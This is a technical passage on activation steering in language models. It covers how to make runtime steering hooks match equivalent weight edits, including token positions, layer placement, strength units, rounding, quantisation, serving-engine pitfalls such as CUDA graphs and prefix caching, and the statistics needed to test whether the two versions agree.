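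The three studies also use different definitions of steering everything. In the example with 200 prompt tokens and 50 answer tokens, Zhu and Zhu's full condition covers 50 positions, starting at the last prompt token. Eshraghi and colleagues steer only the generated tokens. Bao and colleagues steer all 249 positions. Only their version acts where a weight edit would, so its large losses on arithmetic are the most relevant warning for anyone who wants to store a concept vector in a bias.

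But editing every token doesn't always damage reasoning, because the harm also depends on what the vector does. The fixed vectors from the 2025 work on bias-only adaptation act at every token too, yet they raised mathematics scores. They were trained with rewards for correct answers, whereas the concept vectors were trained to bring up an unrelated subject.

Heyman and Vandeputte found no substantial difference between steering only the response and steering both the question and the response. They searched for a suitable strength in each case and compared results at equal coherence, whereas Gao and colleagues compared the strengths themselves. Although Heyman and Vandeputte's finding seems to contradict the others, it can be true alongside Gao and colleagues' finding, because two choices of positions may perform about equally well once tuned yet need very different strengths.

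### Null results that may come from the position

A steering experiment may fail because the direction has no influence on the behaviour or because the edit was in the wrong place. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write multiple-choice questions and steered it, before it wrote the options, to move the correct answer from A to B. Steering at two neighbouring tokens gave different results.

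Steering the last token of the question moved at most 16 to 17% of the answers, while steering the token before it moved over 22%. The last token is usually a question mark, and Tang and colleagues suggest that its activations vary too little to give a good direction. Yet their classifiers could generally predict the answer's position best from that token, so the best token for reading information may not be the best one for changing it. These are the best results over many layers in a test of 200 questions, so the gap of about five points is only suggestive.

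The choice of token positions matters for a null result in *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026). They studied whether Gemma 3 4B, like people, takes different risks after a settled gain or loss than after one that exists only on paper. They found a direction at layer 18 that separated the two situations even in new prompts, but steering along it had no consistent effect on the model's bets. The median change was zero at every strength from −50 to +150, and the average bet rose slightly whether they steered towards "settled" or "on paper".

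Walsh and Barkett conclude that a model can represent something without using it to make decisions. That may be right, but they steered only at the "final active token position". The prompt describes the gain or loss earlier, and the cached keys and values of those earlier tokens stayed unedited. Layers above 18 could still read the original information from them. Editing all prompt tokens would have changed that information too, so their result doesn't predict what a weight edit would do.

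The strengths are also hard to judge. The direction has length one, so a strength of 150 would be a large edit to an activation of length 100, but it would turn an activation of length 10,000 by less than one degree. Repeating the experiment on all tokens, with strengths stated relative to activation length, would show whether the failure came from the direction or from the choice of tokens and strengths.

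### Positions for a test that must predict a weight edit

If a runtime experiment is meant to predict the effect of a weight edit, its hook should edit every position in both prefill and decode, including the first token, the chat template and all earlier turns. In the example, a counter inside the hook should reach 249 for each edited layer. A count of 50 means the hook missed most of the prompt, and a count of 248 probably means it skipped the first token.

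This hook requires a new search for the steering strength. On the models that Gao and colleagues tested, the search would have to start more than ten times lower than for a single token or for output tokens. A trained vector has to be retrained with all positions edited. The test prompts should be about as long as those in actual use, because an all-token edit changes the cached entry of every token in a long document, and a test with 20-token questions wouldn't show the effect of that.

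Experiments that edit fewer positions are still useful for finding a direction or explaining a failure. If editing every token breaks the model, you can find where the damage comes from by applying the edit separately to the prompt alone, the generated tokens alone, and every token except the first, each at the same strength. If the behaviour appears only when the edit skips some of these positions, the edit should stay at runtime, because a weight edit applies to every position.

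An all-token edit is also faster to test. Apart from rounding, the edited model computes the same activations whether it processes a finished text in one pass or generates it token by token, so researchers can compare many steering strengths on a fixed set of answers before generating new ones.

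## Fixing the layer, strength, precision and software

A runtime edit that covers every token can still differ from the weight edit it is supposed to predict. The vector may be added at a different point in the layer, have a different size, lose precision to rounding, or be ignored by the software. These mistakes rarely cause an error message. The model usually still writes fluent text, and only the size of the steering effect is wrong.

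### Where in the layer the vector goes

A hook can add a vector v at several points in a layer, and each point has its own counterpart in the weights. The table uses layer 10 of a Llama-style model with bias terms switched on.

| Where the hook adds v | What takes v as input | Matching weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Input of the layer | Layer 10's attention and MLP, and all later layers | v in layer 9's `down_proj` bias |
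| Output of attention | Layer 10's MLP, and all later layers | v in layer 10's `o_proj` bias |
| Normalised input of the MLP | Layer 10's MLP only | W_g v and W_u v in the biases of `gate_proj` and `up_proj` |
| Output of the MLP or of the whole layer | All later layers | v in layer 10's `down_proj` bias |

Some model families need a correction to the bias. IBM's Granite models, for example, multiply each block's output by a fixed number before adding it to the residual stream. If that number is 0.22, a bias of v adds only 0.22v, so the bias must be v/0.22 to add v. A hook on the whole layer's output needs no correction. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) also adapted an existing method's hook placement before using it on Granite.

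The effect of steering before the MLP varies a lot between models. One test on Winogrande steered one layer at a time in the best direction available, from the original model's activation towards that of a fine-tuned copy. Steering at the output of attention brought a Llama model's next-token probabilities closer to the fine-tuned model's at many layers, especially the middle ones, but it had little effect on a Gemma model after the first layer. Steering after the MLP did affect the Gemma model, most clearly at the tokens that gave the answer.

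The cause is unknown. The two models use different nonlinear functions in their MLPs, but the terms these functions contribute to the first-order formula were of similar size in both. Normalisation or the weight matrices may be responsible. A failure before the MLP is weak evidence against a direction, so it's worth trying the same direction after the MLP.

Descriptions of the steering site often leave its position relative to normalisation unclear. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes its steering as "applied post-LayerNorm" and then gives a formula that adds the vector to the attention output. In a Llama-style layer, normalisation comes before attention, so the phrase could also refer to the normalised input to attention.

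Steering in the two places requires different strengths. In *Steering Under Compression*, the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B had an average length of 9.4 at the steered layer. RMSNorm rescales any activation with 4,096 entries to length 64 before applying its learned multipliers. Adding a vector of length 5 at a right angle therefore turns the stream by 28 degrees but turns the rescaled activation by less than 5 degrees.

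### Layer numbers that are off by one

PyTorch code counts layers from zero and many papers count from one, so "layer 16 of 32" could mean either of two neighbouring layers. When Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a model's hidden states, entry 0 is the output of the embedding, so a 32-layer model returns 33 entries and the output of `layers[10]` is entry 11. Someone who takes the vector from entry 10 and hooks `layers[10]` is steering with a direction from `layers[9]`. Example code from Ultralytics, a computer-vision company, avoids this mistake by taking the vector from entry `layer + 1` and hooking block `layer`.

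This mistake is hard to notice because neighbouring layers often have similar directions, so steering may still work, only slightly worse. It matters more when comparing the two forms, since a hook after `layers[10]` and a bias in `layers[9]` are different edits. Running the same text with and without the addition shows whether it is in the right place. For an addition after `layers[10]`, whether made by a hook or a weight edit, the input of `layers[11]` should change by exactly αd at every token, apart from rounding, and the input of `layers[10]` shouldn't change at all.

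In Hugging Face's Llama code, the last entry comes after the final normalisation, so a direction taken from it doesn't have the same scale as the residual stream. Depths given as percentages can also be ambiguous. For example, Aparin and Gaintseva steered at 75% depth, which is 31.5 in the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, and used layer 31.

### Units of strength

Papers give strength as a multiple of the raw difference between two averages, of a unit vector, or of the typical length of an activation. If the raw difference has length 3 and activations at that layer have a typical length of 9.4, then adding 2 raw differences, 6 unit vectors, or 0.64 activation lengths along the direction is the same edit. A strength of 2 would give a third of the intended edit if applied to a unit vector, and about three times the intended edit if applied to the typical activation length.

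The third unit is the easiest to transfer between models. *Steering Under Compression* used unit vectors to change the length of written-out reasoning in four models. The table gives the range of strengths at which the models still almost always finished their answers.

| Model | Average activation length | Usable strengths | Limit as a share of activation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to +8 | 0.64 to 0.85 |
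| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to +4 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | −40 to +40 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | −200 to +200 | 0.50 |

The upper limits differ by a factor of 50 when measured in unit vectors, but by a factor of less than 6 as a share of activation length. Dividing by activation length is therefore a good way to choose a starting range, but each model still needs its own search. These limits apply to steering at the last token position during generation, and an edit at all tokens would probably need much smaller values.

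"Typical length" also needs a definition, because the first token's very long activation can distort the mean. If the activations of 19 tokens in a 20-token prompt have length 20 and the first token's has length 1,000, the mean is 69 and the median is 20. A strength of half the typical length would then be 34.5 using the mean or 10 using the median. Using the median or leaving out the outliers avoids this problem. Makarov left out the first position and any others of extreme length when fitting the vectors.

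A steering vector scaled to a multiple of the average activation length is constant, so it can be stored in a bias. Scaling it by each token's own activation length gives the edit h + c‖h‖d, which is not affine and so can't be stored that way. *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in that Alan Cooney developed in a UK government repository, offers per-token scaling as an option. Its `norm_match` setting, separate from `scale`, matches the vector's length to the activation's, as the name suggests. This setting needs to be off if the result will be stored in the weights.

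Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its angle, and the two changes have different effects. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation to a set cosine with the concept direction, then varied only its length. At a cosine of 0.7, making activations 20% longer than the originals gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison. Lengthening reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. Two methods matched only by angle can therefore differ in fluency because their activations differ in length.

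### One vector can have different effects at different strengths

Halving a steering vector's strength does not always halve its effect, though people often assume it does. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a counterexample by using gradient descent to train a single vector for four tasks, one of which was to write with negative sentiment. At each of four strengths, the vector steered for only one task. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for its own task, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

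Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the result shows that this behavior is possible, but not how often it happens with a difference of means. Hewitt also accepts that models may treat some directions linearly. But the effect of ordinary vectors can also change with strength, as it did for the reasoning-length vectors in *Steering Under Compression*, which were differences of means. Qwen2.5-7B's median answer grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose from 0 to 40, but at higher strengths its answers ran on to the token limit. Steering in the other direction shortened answers by at most 12 to 30%, depending on the model, and stronger steering made the models return empty answers.

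A bias and an all-token hook produce the same activations at any given strength, but results may differ when the strength changes between methods. Suppose a vector works at strength 50 on the last prompt token, but the weight edit has to use 3 to keep the text readable. The weaker edit might have a smaller version of the same effect or a different effect, so the behaviour has to be measured again at 3. A model that stores two vectors in one bias also has to be tested with both present, even if each worked alone.

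### Rounding a weight edit

Most current models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Between 1/32 and 1/16, these values are about 0.00024 apart. If an edit changes a weight near 0.05 by 0.0001, which is less than half that gap, rounding restores the old value.

Whether this matters depends on the operation. In a column of 4,096 weights, each about 0.02 in size, adjacent bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart. If a direction d is unrelated to the column, the column's component along d will also be around 0.02, and a typical entry of d is 1/64.

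- Projection changes each weight by about 0.02/64, or 0.0003, which is two or three steps. The rounding errors go up as often as down, so they nearly cancel along d, and only about 0.2% of the component remains.
- Scaling with a = −0.1 changes each weight by 0.00003, a quarter of a step. Rounding reverses every one of these changes, and the saved column is identical to the original.

Real matrices also contain much smaller weights, which have finer steps and would still change. A gentle scaling edit would therefore be weaker than intended but would not disappear completely. Adding a steering vector through a new bias avoids the problem because the bias starts at zero and bfloat16 stores small numbers with the same relative accuracy as large ones.

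A runtime edit leaves the weights alone, but the computer rounds the edited activation to the nearest values it can represent. If the average activation length of 267 in Qwen2.5-7B were spread evenly over its 3,584 entries, each entry would be about 4.5, where representable values are 0.03 apart. A unit vector at strength 0.5 changes a typical entry by 0.008, which is lost in rounding. At strength 40 the change is 0.67, or about 21 of those steps, and rounding hardly matters. Weight edits and runtime edits also round at different points in the calculation, so even a mathematically exact fold into the weights won't usually match a runtime hook to the last bit.

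Rounding erased very few of the changes in two published edits of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained changes to selected weights, added them to the originals in 32-bit precision and rounded the result to bfloat16. Of the 139,750 selected weights, 138,772 differed from the originals after rounding. A smaller version changed 1,397 of 1,398. In the other edit, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made without training, 130,188 of 131,072 values changed.

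Less than 1% of the changes disappeared in each case, but these edits were large. Astra's edit multiplied the component it targeted by −5, and a 10% scaling could lose a far larger share of its changes. Counting lost changes also misses the rounding errors in weights that did change. It's better to compute the edit in 32-bit precision, round once, and then compare dᵀ(W′ − W) for the saved matrix with the intended value. If the saved matrix's value is close to zero, rounding has removed the edit.

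### Quantised models

Quantisation compresses weights further, usually to 8 or 4 bits each. Common formats include INT8 for 8 bits and NF4 for 4 bits. The available evidence concerns runtime edits and is mostly reassuring.

*Steering Under Compression* computed separate vectors from the 16-bit, INT8 and NF4 versions of each model. The INT8 vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the NF4 vectors 0.945 to 0.990. For sentiment, the strength needed for a given effect was 0.74 to 1.12 times the 16-bit value, with no consistent trend. At equal effect, steering reduced mathematical accuracy about as much in INT8 as in 16 bits. The NF4 comparison was too imprecise to determine whether the same was true there.

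The larger danger is mistaking the effect of compression for the effect of steering. Without steering, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.5% in 16 bits to 36.5% in NF4. Comparing a runtime edit on a 16-bit model with a weight edit on an NF4 copy would attribute this 18-point drop to the weight edit, so each precision needs its own unsteered baseline.

*Steering Under Compression* left open whether a vector from the full-precision model works on the compressed one. Makarov tested this with a more complex edit against toxicity, which pushes each activation along a mixture of vectors that depends on where the activation lies. The edit acted on both prompt and generated tokens, as a weight edit would. On an NF4 model, the edit fitted at full precision left no significantly more toxicity than one refitted to the NF4 model. Given the uncertainty, the extra toxicity could be at most 14%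 of the toxicity that remains after adding a plain difference of means. This is encouraging for simpler vectors too, but the study covered only two models of about 2 billion parameters, and this edit can't be written exactly as a change to the weights.

Neither study quantised a model after editing its weights, but simple arithmetic suggests that it is safer to edit first and quantise second. Suppose 4-bit levels lie 0.005 apart and projection changes each weight by 0.0003. In a full-precision model, the weights lie at all distances from the boundaries between levels. About 6% of them will cross a boundary and move by 0.005 when quantised, so the average change is still 0.0003. In the column above, the remaining error along d would be about 7% of the component. In a model that is already quantised, every weight sits exactly on a level, and a change of 0.0003 is too small to move any of them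 to the next. Common 8-bit and 4-bit schemes leave bias terms in 16 bits, so an addition stored in a bias should survive in either order.

Other schemes may behave differently. *Steering Under Compression* did not test GPTQ or AWQ, two popular methods that use sample data to choose the compressed weights, nor did it test schemes that also quantise activations.

### Hooks in research libraries and serving engines

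A research library and a serving engine may use the same checkpoint but run different code. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard PyTorch hook can intercept a value only where one module passes it to another. Serving engines also fuse operations, combining several steps into one piece of GPU code, so the values in between may never exist in memory. With FlashAttention, the usual fused form of attention, a hook can't reach the attention weights.

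Fusion can also change what a hook receives. In vLLM's Llama code, a layer returns the MLP's output and the older part of the residual stream as separate tensors, which the next layer adds during normalisation. A hook that adds v to the MLP's output gives the correct sum. A hook that projects d out of the MLP's output leaves the older part unchanged, so it matches a weight edit to that layer's `down_proj` rather than a projection of the stream. In Hugging Face's library, the layer returns the full stream, so the same hook would project d out of all of it.

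A hook can affect the output even if it only copies a value. Yu and colleagues tested such hooks in vLLM with Qwen3-0.6B. Copying values in the MLP left the output bit-for-bit identical. Copying attention's queries or keys changed the output in bfloat16 but not in 32-bit precision, because the copy broke up a fused operation and forced an extra rounding. The control run should therefore keep the hook in place and set α to zero.

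Other hooks never run because vLLM, to save time, records the model's GPU operations as a CUDA graph and replays them without running the Python code. An ordinary hook is Python code, so the replay skips it. The vLLM plug-in by Ko and colleagues builds the steering operation into the graph by default, and its PyTorch hooks work only in the slower "eager" mode, which doesn't use graphs. An engine that used graphs only for decode would run a Python hook on the prompt but skip it for the answer. A simple test is to set a strength that should reduce the text to nonsense. If the answer stays fluent, the hook isn't running where it should.

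Batching can also make a hook steer the wrong tokens. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that serving engines combine the tokens of all current requests into one long list, with prompt and answer tokens side by side. A hook that edits "the last position" steers only the last request in the list, while a hook that edits everything also steers other users' requests. *vLLM-lens* avoids this by finding where each request begins and editing only that request's tokens. A weight edit doesn't need to locate requests, but it steers every request the model serves.

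#### Libraries that rewrite the weights

TransformerLens uses its own implementation of the transformer, and its original loader rewrites the weights by default. The loader moves the learned multipliers of each normalisation step into the matrices that follow. For some models, it also applies the centring described earlier. The rewritten model gives the same next-token probabilities, but some of its activations and weights differ from those in the checkpoint.

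Suppose the rescaled activation has an entry of 2 and the learned multiplier is 0.5. The original model passes 1 to the next matrix, while the rewritten model passes 2 to a matrix whose corresponding weights are halved. A vector measured after normalisation in one version therefore has the wrong scale in the other. Vectors from the residual stream of a Llama model can be used in either version because the rewriting doesn't change the stream. For a weight edit, the easiest solution is to switch off the rewriting or to apply the edit to the original checkpoint instead of exporting the rewritten matrices.

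### Prompts cached without the edit

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt. Serving engines save the keys and values computed for that text and reuse them for later requests. If they were computed without steering, a later request can combine a steered answer with an unsteered prompt.

According to vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation, the engine divides a prompt into blocks and identifies each by its tokens, the block before it, and extra information such as the LoRA adapter in use. The documentation does not list steering vectors as part of this extra information. If an unsteered baseline runs first, a steered request with the same prompt may therefore reuse the baseline's cache. With a 200-token prompt and 16-token blocks, the engine would reuse the first 192 tokens (12 full blocks), and the steering hook would edit only the last 8 prompt tokens and the answer.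 If the steered request runs first, the baseline may reuse its steered cache.

This mistake shows up as results that depend on the order of the runs. Switching off prefix caching during experiments prevents it. In production, each vLLM request can include a `cache_salt`, an extra value that goes into the first block's identifier and so affects the identifiers of all later blocks. Using a different salt for each combination of vector, layer, strength and position rule keeps their caches separate. Blum and colleagues say their own system doesn't yet support sharing cached prefixes between differently steered requests.

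Some deployments also keep a cache outside the engine and share it among several servers. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) explains that the software connecting the engine to this store uses its own key to decide which requests match. A salt helps only if that key includes it. The store also persists when the deployment changes, so if the key contains the model's name but not its version, an edited checkpoint under the old name could load cached keys and values that the unedited model computed.

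### Speed

Wu (2025) estimates in *On representation steering* that adding a vector at one layer takes about 0.0002% of a 7-billion-parameter model's computation. Nearly all of any measured slowdown therefore comes from the surrounding software.

Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare their own system, which builds the edit into vLLM's graph, with two research libraries that run without graphs. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested another vLLM extension on a 1.5-billion-parameter model generating long answers in batches.

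| Software | Layers steered | Cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | One | 443% more time per token | vLLM, unsteered |
| NNsight | One | 154% more time per token | vLLM, unsteered |
| OrigaMI | One | 1.2% more time per token | vLLM, unsteered |
| EasySteer | One | 4.2% fewer tokens per second | vLLM, unsteered |
| EasySteer | All 28 | 6.5% fewer tokens per second | vLLM, unsteered |

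The first two figures include the slowdown from running outside an optimised engine, so they overstate how much steering itself slows generation. The same applies to Xu and colleagues' result that EasySteer is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as two older steering libraries, because those libraries run on Hugging Face's Transformers instead of vLLM. The 1.8-fold slowdown of the runtime honest LLaMA is a fairer measure of how hooks affect speed, because it was measured against normal generation with Transformers.

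The speed gained by moving an edit into the weights also depends on the kind of edit. EasySteer can build a simple addition into the graph, but Blum and colleagues found that its mode for more complex edits reduced throughput by up to 39%. Plain addition is the easiest edit to store in a bias, but it also takes the least compute to run, so moving it into the weights gains little speed if the serving engine is well built. The edits that slow an engine most, such as those applied only under certain conditions, often have no exact weight form.

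## Testing whether the two versions agree

If a runtime edit and a weight edit give different behaviour scores, the cause could be a wrong unit, a skipped token, a rounding error or chance. The cause is easiest to find by comparing the two versions first at strength zero, then on activations at the edited site, then on next-token probabilities for fixed text, and finally on behaviour. A failure at one step affects every later measurement, so it needs to be fixed before the next test. The runtime hook needs to cover every token because the weight edit does.

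### Run both versions at strength zero

One test compares both versions with the original model at α = 0. The runtime version keeps its hook in place, and the weight version still goes through the editing script and is saved with any new bias terms. Given the same text in the same software, all three should produce identical next-token scores, because adding zero changes nothing. Any difference comes from the software, such as a hook that breaks up a fused operation or a script that saves the weights in another number format.

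Running one version twice is also useful. In *Vega-Fafnir*, a study of rounding in text generation, Khan and R (2026) ran the same model twice with the same settings on 60 prompts and got identical text every time, so they could attribute later differences to the changes they made.

If the two versions have to run on different software, comparing the model on both without steering measures how much the software affects the results. *From Behavior to Mechanism* compared Llama-3.3-70B on a commercial service with a local copy whose steering hook was set to zero. It measured how often each asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The local copy did so on 40% of 50 test prompts, and the hosted model on 42% of the full 100.

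The prompt-by-prompt comparison is more informative. Of the 50 local answers, 48 received the same label as their hosted counterparts. Inconsistent judging alone could explain the other two, since judges who labelled a sample of answers twice gave the same label 96.3% of the time. But with only 50 prompts, the true share of changed labels could be as high as 13%.

### Compare activations just after the edited site

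One test runs the same prompt through the unedited model and both edited versions, recording the activation just after the edited site at every token. It then subtracts the unedited activation from each edited one and compares the two changes.

Comparing whole activations can hide the complete failure of a weight edit. Modular's *Logit comparison*, a guide to checking one implementation of a model against another, lists cosine distance among its measures for output scores, but this measure is too insensitive for activations. If an activation has length 100 and the edit should add a vector of length 5 at a right angle, the edited and unedited activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999. A weight edit that did nothing would therefore seem to match the hook almost perfectly.

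For an addition, the weight version's change along d divided by the runtime version's change along d should be 1 at every token, apart from rounding. A ratio of 0.22 at every token suggests that the model multiplies each block's output by 0.22. A ratio that varies from token to token suggests that the weight edit depends on its input, as a rank-one change does. For a projection, both versions should leave no component along d.

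If the edit covers several layers, the comparison should start at the first and move upwards. The mistake is in the first layer where the changes differ. One prompt is usually enough for a dense model, but a mixture-of-experts model needs enough text to use every expert.

### Compare next-token probabilities on the same text

Next, feed both versions the same finished text and compare their probabilities for the next token at each position. KL divergence measures the difference:

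KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

The KL divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the runtime version's probability for a token and q is the weight version's. If there are only two possible tokens, and the runtime version gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the weight version gives each 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02 nats. Averaging this over all positions measures the overall difference, but the largest values are worth checking too, because an average can hide a large error at a few tokens. Another useful measure is how often both versions give the highest probability to the same token.

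llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, can make this comparison between two checkpoints. According to the README that Debian distributes with it, the program saves one model's scores for a text and then computes the KL divergence of a second model from them. The file takes up 37 GiB for Llama 3 on the Wikitext-2 test set, so a shorter text may be more practical. llama.cpp's *llama perplexity* documentation also lists the share of positions where the top token agrees. The text should include steered answers, because encyclopedia articles may rarely bring up the behaviour that the edit changes.

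A KL divergence of 0.002 nats looks small, but whether it is depends on how much the edit itself changes the model. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a useful approximation for two vectors u and v added just before the final scores:

KL ≈ ½(u − v)ᵀF(u − v)

The matrix F describes how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in each direction. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* derives the formula for small differences, where KL divergence grows with the square of the difference between the vectors. If a weight edit has 90% of the intended strength, its KL divergence from the runtime version is only about 1% of the runtime version's divergence from the unedited model. At half strength, it is about 25%. If steering moves the model by 0.008 nats and the two versions differ by 0.002, the weight edit may therefore be working at half strength. Small edits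 at earlier layers should behave similarly.

The other useful reference is the disagreement caused by rounding alone. Khan and R ran Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16 on fixed text in several mathematically equivalent ways, such as one token at a time or the whole text at once. The top token differed at 0.7 to 0.9% of positions. An exact fold could easily show similar disagreement if the two versions round differently, so 99% agreement on the top token is not evidence of a mistake.

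### Why generated texts still diverge

Two versions that agree at 99% of positions may still write different answers to most prompts. Khan and R had the model write up to 128 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. With the same weights throughout, padding the prompt changed 68% of the answers and processing four prompts at once changed 69%.

If each token has a 0.8% chance of differing between the two versions, the chance of at least one difference in 128 tokens is 1 − 0.992¹²⁸, or 64%. After the first difference, the versions continue from different text, so their later tokens also differ, even if their probabilities would match on the same text. In one example, after "Two-thirds of the remainder are to", one run continued with "her" and another with "family".

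These differences arise where two tokens are almost equally likely. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each token and then converts the scores to probabilities. At every first difference that Khan and R found, the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart, so the top token was at most 1.5 times as likely as the runner-up. The median gap over all positions was 3.12, which makes the top token about 23 times as likely as the runner-up. A first difference at a gap of 3 would therefore suggest a real disagreement between the two versions.

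The share of identical texts depends heavily on number format and text length. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, van den Bosch (2026) found that 94% of 2,700 texts from Mistral-7B stayed identical when the model checked several tokens at once. The model ran in float16, which has finer steps than bfloat16. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model across hardware and batch settings. More than 90% of its answers to mathematics problems diverged in bfloat16, but only 2.2% did in 32-bit precision. Running both versions in 32-bit precision is therefore a good way to tell rounding errors from a real difference.

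The two versions can word an answer differently and still behave the same way. Of 192 multiple-choice answers whose text had changed, Khan and R found that only 2 had a different option letter. Early differences can affect the result more when the reasoning is longer, and Khan and R cite earlier work that found accuracy shifts of up to 9%.

### Compare behaviour over a range of strengths

Behaviour and capability scores come last, and testing a range of strengths is more informative than testing one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* tested strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12, and the model asked clarifying questions on 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86% of prompts, respectively. If a weight version of this edit reached 50% at strength 6 and 60% at strength 12, it would be following the same curve at half the strength. A test at strength 6 alone would show only a difference between 50% and 60%,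 which could easily be due to chance with 50 prompts.

Every comparison should include the unedited model and random edits, which show whether the effect depends on the chosen direction or whether any disturbance would produce it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested difference-of-means vectors at 109 settings. These vectors shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same length. Vectors built from shuffled labels also had almost no effect. A stricter control used random vectors adjusted to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts, and these also had little effect on the behaviour. This control is the best of the three for comparing edits, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

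A random direction is a weak control for projection. In a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, it accounts for an average of 1/8,192 of the activation's squared length, so removing it changes the activation little. When *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed a random direction at every layer, clarifying questions fell from 21 to 19 of 50, although 42 of the 50 texts changed. Removing the fitted direction lowered the count to 9, but that may also have changed the activations more.

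A weight edit also needs a control for position. If the edit changes selected weights, the control applies the same changes to randomly chosen weights in the same matrices. If it adds αd to a bias, the control shuffles the entries of αd, which keeps its length but changes its direction. The random edit is worth running at runtime too, because folding should work equally well for any direction.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

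Suppose the runtime version refuses 45 of 100 harmful requests and the weight version refuses 53 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +22 percentage points, so the two versions could refuse equally often, or the weight version could refuse far more often.

Showing equivalence requires a margin, the largest difference you are willing to ignore. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. With the standard 5% error rate for each test, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. A difference can be statistically detectable and still be within the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, four models had detectable differences between the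 languages that were well within the 10-point margin.

Researchers have to set the margin before seeing the results. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 5 of 10 pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all 10 at a margin of 0.03. For steering, the margin should also be small compared with the effect of the edit. A 3-point margin is reasonable if steering raises refusals by 30 points, but useless if it raises them by 4.

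#### How many items a test needs

If each version answers its own set of independent items, the number needed per version to estimate the difference to within w at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × 2p(1 − p) / w²

With success rates near 45% and w = 0.03, this gives 3.84 × 0.495 / 0.0009, or about 2,100 items per version.

Giving both versions the same items reduces this number, because items that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the uncertainty about a difference near zero. The share of items on which only one version succeeds then replaces the term 2p(1 − p).

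| Items on which only one version succeeds | Items needed for ±3 points |
|---|---|
| 49.5% (as if the versions were unrelated) | 2,113 |
| 20% | 854 |
| 10% | 427 |
| 5% | 213 |

Showing equivalence within a 3-point margin takes more items than getting a 95% interval of ±3 points, because that interval fits inside the margin only if the observed difference is exactly zero. The formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives 687 paired items for a 3-point margin and 10% disagreement. The paper states an 80% chance of success if there is no true difference, but that is the chance for each one-sided test, and the chance that both succeed is only about 60%. An 80% chance that both succeed takes about 950 items.

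All these numbers assume independent items, and paraphrases of the same request are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions can triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling each question with its paraphrases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do paired comparisons for grouped items. If the model samples its answers at random, averaging several answers per item also reduces noise. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being measured.

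A test of whether the two versions agree should be able to detect a difference when there is one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) included two shortcuts known to reduce quality, and the test detected both. For steering, you could build a weight edit at half the intended strength and check that the test detects the difference.

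### Equal scores can hide different effects

Two versions can have the same score while succeeding on different items. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 published evaluations. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the two models had answered different questions correctly. A comparison should therefore report how many items changed from success to failure and how many changed from failure to success, along with the difference in scores.

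Two edits can also get equal scores while using different directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

A more serious problem is that an edit may raise a score without changing the intended judgement. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether an action is taboo (always option A), normal (B) or expected (C) in some situation. They then changed only what the letters stood for, keeping the vector, layer, token position and strength fixed.

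Suppose the vector should steer towards "expected", and the test now uses A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector that follows the meaning should favour A, while one that follows the old letter should favour C. The table shows the average shifts for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each shift is the change in the log-probability gap between the target option and its alternative, minus the effect of random vectors.

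| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift following the old letters | Shift following the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

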